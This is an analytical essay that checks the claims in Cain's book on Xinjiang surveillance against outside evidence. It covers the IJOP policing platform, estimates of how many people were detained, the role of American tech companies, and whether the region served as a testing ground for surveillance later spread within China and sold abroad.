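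Chao had tried to verify the story before Al Jazeera broadcast it. He confirmed Ahmet's hometown through other informants and compared his description of the camps with those of other Uyghurs. Contacts in the US military and NATO intelligence also told him that militants were believed to be hiding in the part of Afghanistan that Ahmet described. But Ahmet had once set out to join the militants himself, and a genuine recruit would know their hiding places as well as a spy posing as one. This check therefore supports Ahmet's claim to have been there but doesn't show who sent him.

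Cain's own inquiries in Zonguldak were similarly limited. Two Uyghurs there told him they had heard that Ahmet lived in the town, but they knew little about his life. Ahmet is the only source for what his interrogators said to him and for their threats against his mother.

These accounts also don't establish who ordered the shooting. Ahmet blamed China and told Radio Free Asia that he had no Uyghur enemies. The Turkish police said only that they were investigating. According to Ayup, Ahmet's former boss in Karamay contacted Ahmet after the Al Jazeera broadcast and warned him not to expect Turkey's protection. The warning makes Ahmet's suspicion reasonable, although Ayup heard about it from Ahmet.

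Revenge is another possible motive. Ahmet had earlier told Chao that if the Chinese state did not come after him, Uyghurs he had betrayed would, and that they had every right to. Cain says Ahmet was about to give the BBC an interview, which might have been a reason to silence him, but by then he had been telling his story to the media for nearly two years. Cain does not say in his testimony who sent the gunman. At the bookshop he said it was "probably" Chinese intelligence, "or somewhere", which is a fair guess but only a guess.

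### Tom Miller's "string of clangers"

The fact-checkers missed some errors. Miller, reviewing the book for *The Spectator*, found much of it absorbing but says Cain has little experience of China and that "it shows". He wrote "Can we take this seriously?" in the margin after what he calls "a string of clangers".

His best example is Cain's claim that China "completed its project of national revival" in 2020, when the official target is 2049. Cain made a similar slip when he told Strangio that China set up the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security body, in 1996. It was founded in 2001 and grew out of a looser group that first met in 1996.

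Miller is less convincing when he complains that Cain makes Xinjiang sound like the American Midwest. He quotes the drive "to the grocery store to grab something for dinner" and the "six-pack of beer", and asks whether the police also stop people on their way home from the taco joint. This is mainly an objection to Cain's vocabulary. A more serious problem is that both phrases come from the imagined day in the prologue, so readers cannot trace details such as the beer to any particular witness.

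Cain says he had already spent a lot of time in China when he began the research, but it was one of many countries he covered. Schluessel, who specialises in Chinese history, makes no complaint about factual errors and praises Cain's access to insiders and executives. The two reviewers could both be right, since Cain may well be more reliable on companies and exiles than on Chinese politics. The checking he describes was strongest on refugees' stories, camp buildings and technology firms, so a passing remark about national revival could easily have gone unchecked.

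Cain relied heavily on other people's reporting, which Miller also criticizes, and this limits what the fact-checking can prove. If Cain took a claim from *The New York Times* and his fact-checker then found it there, they established only that he had copied it correctly. Finding the claim in the newspaper adds support if an exile had told Cain the same thing from personal experience. His use of others' reporting need not make the book less accurate, and some of those reporters knew China better than he did.

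## Does other evidence support the book's claims?

None of Cain's three narrators saw the finished IJOP from the inside. Other investigators have examined the police software, purchasing records and leaked government files, and some found people who had worked with the platform.

### Did the platform flag people for trivial conduct?

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports what the Berlin security company Cure53 found in the code of a phone app that officials in Xinjiang used to communicate with the IJOP. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could see what the app asked officials to look for but not how the central system worked. The app labelled people as suspicious if they avoided the front door, did not socialise with neighbours, used an unusual amount of electricity, or used WhatsApp or any of fifty other network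 tools. Officials who visited homes typically asked whether the family owned exercise equipment. These findings directly support Cain's example of the back door and give some support to his example of sudden exercise.

A leaked spreadsheet shows what could happen to such people. It names more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in the west of the region, and an anonymous source gave it to Radio Free Asia. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) reports that Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives when researchers showed them the list. Officials had detained people for switching off their phones repeatedly, for travelling to other parts of China, or for being "untrustworthy" and born after 1980. They detained one man for having studied the Koran in the mid-1980s. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about a tenth of the detainees,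 but accused nobody in that group of committing or plotting violence.

It is harder to say how much the software decided. The best figures come from the *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), a confidential document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as part of the China Cables. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious and sent their names to officials in four southern prefectures. The officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to "education and training", placed 706 in criminal detention and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They had not yet detained another 5,508.

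A third of the people on the list had not yet been detained, but officials had not necessarily cleared them. The bulletin complained about suspects who had died, moved away or used somebody else's papers, and it told local officials to search harder.

Officials still had some choice over whom to detain. One official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that they began by arresting people who had spread terrorist videos or taken part in riots. Then every district got an arrest quota, and they started picking up people who argued with neighbours, drank or were lazy, and calling them extremists. Later, the official said, they tired of this and asked flagged villagers leading questions so that they could report that all was well. The quotas therefore sent people to the camps whom a computer may not have flagged, and the leading questions kept some flagged people out.

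*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, adds testimony from 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang. Six people told the agency about arrest quotas. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the regional government, said superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie". When the IJOP flagged a Kazakh pharmacist for visiting her parents abroad, her boss assumed the flag was a mistake until he saw her name in the system.

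Kang's sources also support what Cain's anonymous technology workers told him about the quality of the software. Engineers at the contractor Landasoft rushed to fix a bug so that the police could release hundreds of people whom the program had classed as high-risk. A former officer checked people's identity cards and found that cameras had often misidentified them.

The evidence conflicts with one part of Cain's explanation. His sources described an algorithm that searched for correlations and produced alerts the police often could not explain. Human Rights Watch found that much of the IJOP seemed to follow simple rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the registered owner of the car. Somebody has to write a rule like that, and can explain its purpose. The Aksu spreadsheet has a column for the reason behind each flag. One woman was flagged for "links to sensitive countries", which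 meant four calls, timed to the second, from her sister's foreign number.

So officials could often see why the system had flagged someone. Residents could not, which is enough to support Cain's argument about fear. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may also have used more complicated methods. The claim that the platform flagged people for trivial conduct is well supported, but there is only partial support for the claim that its reasoning baffled the police.

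### How many people did the state detain?

Cain told Congress that "about 1.8 million people" had been in the camps. Others use the number more carefully. LiCAS News' *Big data program in China targets Xinjiang's Muslims*, for example, gives "up to 1.8 million". The number appears to come from Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who works from Chinese government documents. In 2019 he suggested 1.5 million, the figure in Miller's review, then raised it to as many as 1.8 million. He extrapolated from partial local data, so 1.8 million is the top of an estimated range, not a count.

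Lower estimates have weaknesses too. In 2018 the group Chinese Human Rights Defenders estimated that about a million people were detained by asking eight Uyghurs what share of their villages had disappeared into camps and applying the answer to the wider population. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2019 that up to a million people were in the camps, and Kang gives a figure of around a million for camps and prisons together. Schluessel cites an estimate of 10 percent of Uyghurs, or roughly 1.1 million.

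Some of the disagreement is about what to count. The camps could have held a million people at one time and a larger number in total, because some, like Maysem, got out. If officials had kept sending people to camps at the rate recorded in the IJOP bulletin for that June week, they would have detained about 800,000 in a year from four prefectures alone, but one week's figures aren't enough to establish that they did.

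The Xinjiang Police Files of 2022 allow a better check. A hacker took them from police computers in two counties and passed them to Zenz, who published them with the BBC and other news organisations. They include thousands of photographs of detainees, and orders to shoot people who tried to escape. In Konasheher, a mainly Uyghur county near Kashgar, they show 22,762 people in a camp or prison during 2017 and 2018, more than 12 percent of the adults. The same proportion across Xinjiang's minorities would be about 1.2 million adults. But detention may have been more common in the south, where Konasheher is, than elsewhere, and the 1.2 million figure includes prisoners, whom estimates for the camps leave out.

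For its assessment of August 2022, the UN human rights office interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in the facilities. It concluded that the state had detained a substantial proportion of the region's Muslim minorities between 2017 and 2019, but did not settle on a number. It said this might amount to crimes against humanity but, unlike Cain, did not call it genocide.

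China dismissed the assessment as disinformation and says that all the "trainees" had graduated by the end of 2019. It has not published a figure for the camps to compare with these estimates. The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that there were no large-scale human rights violations, but its own officials' bulletins and photographs make that difficult to believe.

Strong evidence supports the detention of roughly a million people. Cain's figure of 1.8 million is possible, but he should have written "up to 1.8 million".

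### Officials in the bed, nappies in the basket

Cain told Roughol that a woman whose husband is in a camp will often wake up beside a man the government has appointed. He thought a published rule required the two to stay three centimetres, or perhaps three inches, apart.

The story probably comes from Radio Free Asia's *Male Chinese 'Relatives' Assigned to Uyghur Homes Co-sleep With Female 'Hosts'*, which relies on people who had overseen these visits. Business Insider repeats what two officials told the broadcaster. One said that a bed normally held one or two people, or three in cold weather, and that it was now considered normal for women to sleep on the same platform as their male "relatives". The other, from Yengisar county, insisted that the women and their "relatives" always kept three feet apart. If this is Cain's source, he misremembered the distance as inches and mistook an official's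 remark for a regulation.

Both officials said the visitors never tried to take advantage of the women, but officials were unlikely to tell a foreign broadcaster anything else. The visits certainly took place. In *Violent Paternalism*, the anthropologist Darren Byler (2018) writes that more than a million civil servants had to spend weeks with Muslim families and assess whether they should be sent to the camps. Other evidence partly supports the bed-sharing claim. Bed-sharing happened, and local officials thought it normal, but nobody knows how many households it affected.

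Cain's claim that buying nappies, beer and video games affects a person's trust ranking with the government has much less support. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identifies the Sesame Credit executive who gave the nappies and video games examples as Li Yingyun, the parent company's technology director. Li was talking about a commercial score, and even for that score the remark was more of an illustration than a rule. In an interview on the Chinese site Huxiu (2015), Sesame said that buying video games would not by itself lower anyone's score.

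Li does not mention beer in the remark. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said that he and his colleagues arrested drunkards, but they did it to fill a quota, not because a shop had reported a purchase.

Cain was right that the authorities in Xinjiang scored people. Kang reports that administrators sorted people into high, medium and low risk, often with a 100-point scale. They took off points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or just being Uyghur. But Cain's claim about shopping is unsupported, and the real scale was more openly based on ethnicity than the one he described.

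### What did American companies supply?

Cain's examples mostly concern chips, investment and artificial intelligence research. The Associated Press investigation goes further back, to the databases and police software that the later system depended on. The reporters had tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from Landasoft, thousands of procurement documents, and interviews with more than 100 engineers, executives, officials and police officers.

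By 2009, Xinjiang's police were using IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products, according to three engineers who worked for the regional government at the time. The reporters confirmed this from contracts. After the riots in July 2009, officials decided to combine records from banks, railways and phone companies in a central database. In 2011 IBM bought i2, a program that helps police find connections between people, and licensed Landasoft, a Shanghai firm, to sell it in China. Landasoft later made its own version. One of its project managers wrote that the platform "is developed based on i2", and Kang reports that this software powered the IJOP.

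Human Rights Watch had used procurement notices to trace the IJOP to a different supplier, a subsidiary of the state military contractor CETC. Both findings can be true, since a main contractor may well have used another company's software, but neither investigation explains how the two firms' work fitted together.

IBM replied that it had no record of any sale of i2 to the Xinjiang police, that it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and that it had banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. Landasoft signed its contracts with the Xinjiang police in the autumn of 2015. If IBM's dates are right, it did not supply the IJOP, although a copy of its design remained in use. The lack of a record does not rule out sales of i2 to the Xinjiang police, because leaked emails show agents selling it to them, and IBM might have no record of a sale made through an agent.

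Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's investigation into how US tech companies enabled China's digital police state* reports that Nvidia and Intel helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras, and that they ended partnerships with the top two in 2019. Nvidia said that it does not make surveillance systems or work with the police in China. Several other firms, including Dell and Cisco, said they complied with export controls. This may be true, because the American export ban on police equipment, which followed the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, does not cover general-purpose products that police can also use.

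Kang's account groups together very different kinds of sale. Police forces everywhere need databases, so an Oracle logo on a screen in Urumqi is weak evidence of what Oracle intended. Dell's 2019 advertisement for a laptop with "all-race recognition" is harder to excuse, as is Thermo Fisher's marketing of DNA kits to Chinese police as suitable for Uyghurs and Tibetans. The evidence supports Cain's claim that American firms helped to build the system, and if anything his examples understate their role.

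In his 2021 testimony, Cain urged Congress to subsidise American chipmaking and to block imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. Congress has since done both, but neither measure stops a distributor from selling American software to the Chinese police.

### Was Xinjiang a testing ground?

Cain's word "laboratory" could mean that the authorities tried their tools in Xinjiang before anywhere else, that police then used them across China, or that companies sold them abroad.

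Much of what the police used in Xinjiang came from elsewhere. Chen Quanguo brought the street-corner police stations from Tibet. In Beijing in 2004, officials had tried out the "grid system", which divides a town into small units for closer watching. The national police ministry took its model of intelligence-led policing from Britain. Human Rights Watch describes Xinjiang as one of several centres of surveillance technology in China that borrow from one another. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) writes that people often see Tibet as the prototype and Xinjiang as the place where the state scaled the system up.

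The state also experimented in Xinjiang. The authorities collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents aged 12 to 65, and Human Rights Watch knew of no other region that had forced a whole population to give such samples on that scale. In 2017 CETC and the police opened a national laboratory for big data and "social security" in Urumqi, and the laboratory gave grants to 16 research projects. This evidence partly supports the claim that the methods were "tried there first". The state tested how far it could take them in Xinjiang, but it had not invented most of them there.

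The clearest sign that Xinjiang's methods have spread within China comes from Ningxia, the region with the highest concentration of Hui Muslims. A January 2020 procurement document shows that CETC built an IJOP in Yinchuan, the regional capital, for nearly $43 million. It is unclear how the police use it. Reuters' *From laboratory in far west, China's surveillance state spreads quietly* also drew on procurement documents and found that the kind of technology used in Xinjiang was reaching Shanghai and Beijing. Liu Yuliang, a former civil servant in Xinjiang, told the Associated Press that every city in China was copying the model.

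Similar equipment can have a common origin, though. Police in Jiangsu, on the east coast, use train tickets, hotel bookings and phone calls to track a farming family who are fighting for their land. Their system grew out of the Golden Shield, a national police project that began around 2000. ChinaFile analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and found that officials all over the country were buying surveillance equipment with only partial coordination.

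Hong Kong is a similar case. Kondi counts it among the places that Xinjiang's tools and tactics reached. But *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that one of the purchases in her study was of fingerprint and palm-print systems from a subsidiary of the French company Thales. Police forces bought such systems long before the IJOP. The evidence therefore partly supports the claimed spread across China. Ningxia is the best example, and much of the resemblance elsewhere is looser.

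Cain bases his account of sales abroad largely on Huawei's "Safe City" systems, which give a city's police networked cameras and a control centre. He names Mexico, Brazil, Serbia, Singapore, Turkey, Spain and South Africa among the customers. In 2019 Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 73 agreements in 52 countries, so the trade is large.

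There is good evidence that China exports surveillance technology, but it is doubtful how much of that technology comes from Xinjiang. Shenzhen, on the south coast, began installing cameras in large numbers in 2006, three years before the Urumqi riots, under a police programme that was also called Safe City. A Brookings Institution study that Cain quotes found that countries were more likely to buy Chinese systems if they were strategically important to Beijing, and also if they had high crime rates. Many buyers may just want help with crime, though some will also use the cameras against opponents. None of Cain's examples involves a foreign government buying software that picks out ordinary people for detention, so the claim that China exports what is distinctive about Xinjiang is so far unsupported.

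### Policing in Xinjiang since the book

Officials were already using the IJOP for more than finding suspects before Cain published his book. Human Rights Watch found that by 2018 and 2019 they were using its data to vet applicants for police jobs or poverty relief, and to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for supervised factory work in other parts of China. The system was also connected to second-hand car dealers' records.

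Government purchases of surveillance equipment continued after the period of mass detention that the UN office described. Kondi's data, according to Tatlow and Feng, include 112,077 government procurement records from Xinjiang between September 2020 and April 2025, and another 21,572 from the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs its own cities there. Police bureaus were the main buyers of surveillance equipment in all the regions she studied. They were buying biometric systems that use AI, mostly through Chinese distributors, and much of the hardware came from Hikvision and other manufacturers under American sanctions. These records are good evidence of what the police wanted, but they can't show whether the equipment works or how many people are still in detention.

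Sanctions on named foreign suppliers matter less as Chinese manufacturers improve, and Kondi recommends acting against distributors and end users as well. But the break with American technology is incomplete. C4ADS (2026) examined the data centres that store and process Xinjiang's surveillance data and found that compatibility with American products was still a requirement.
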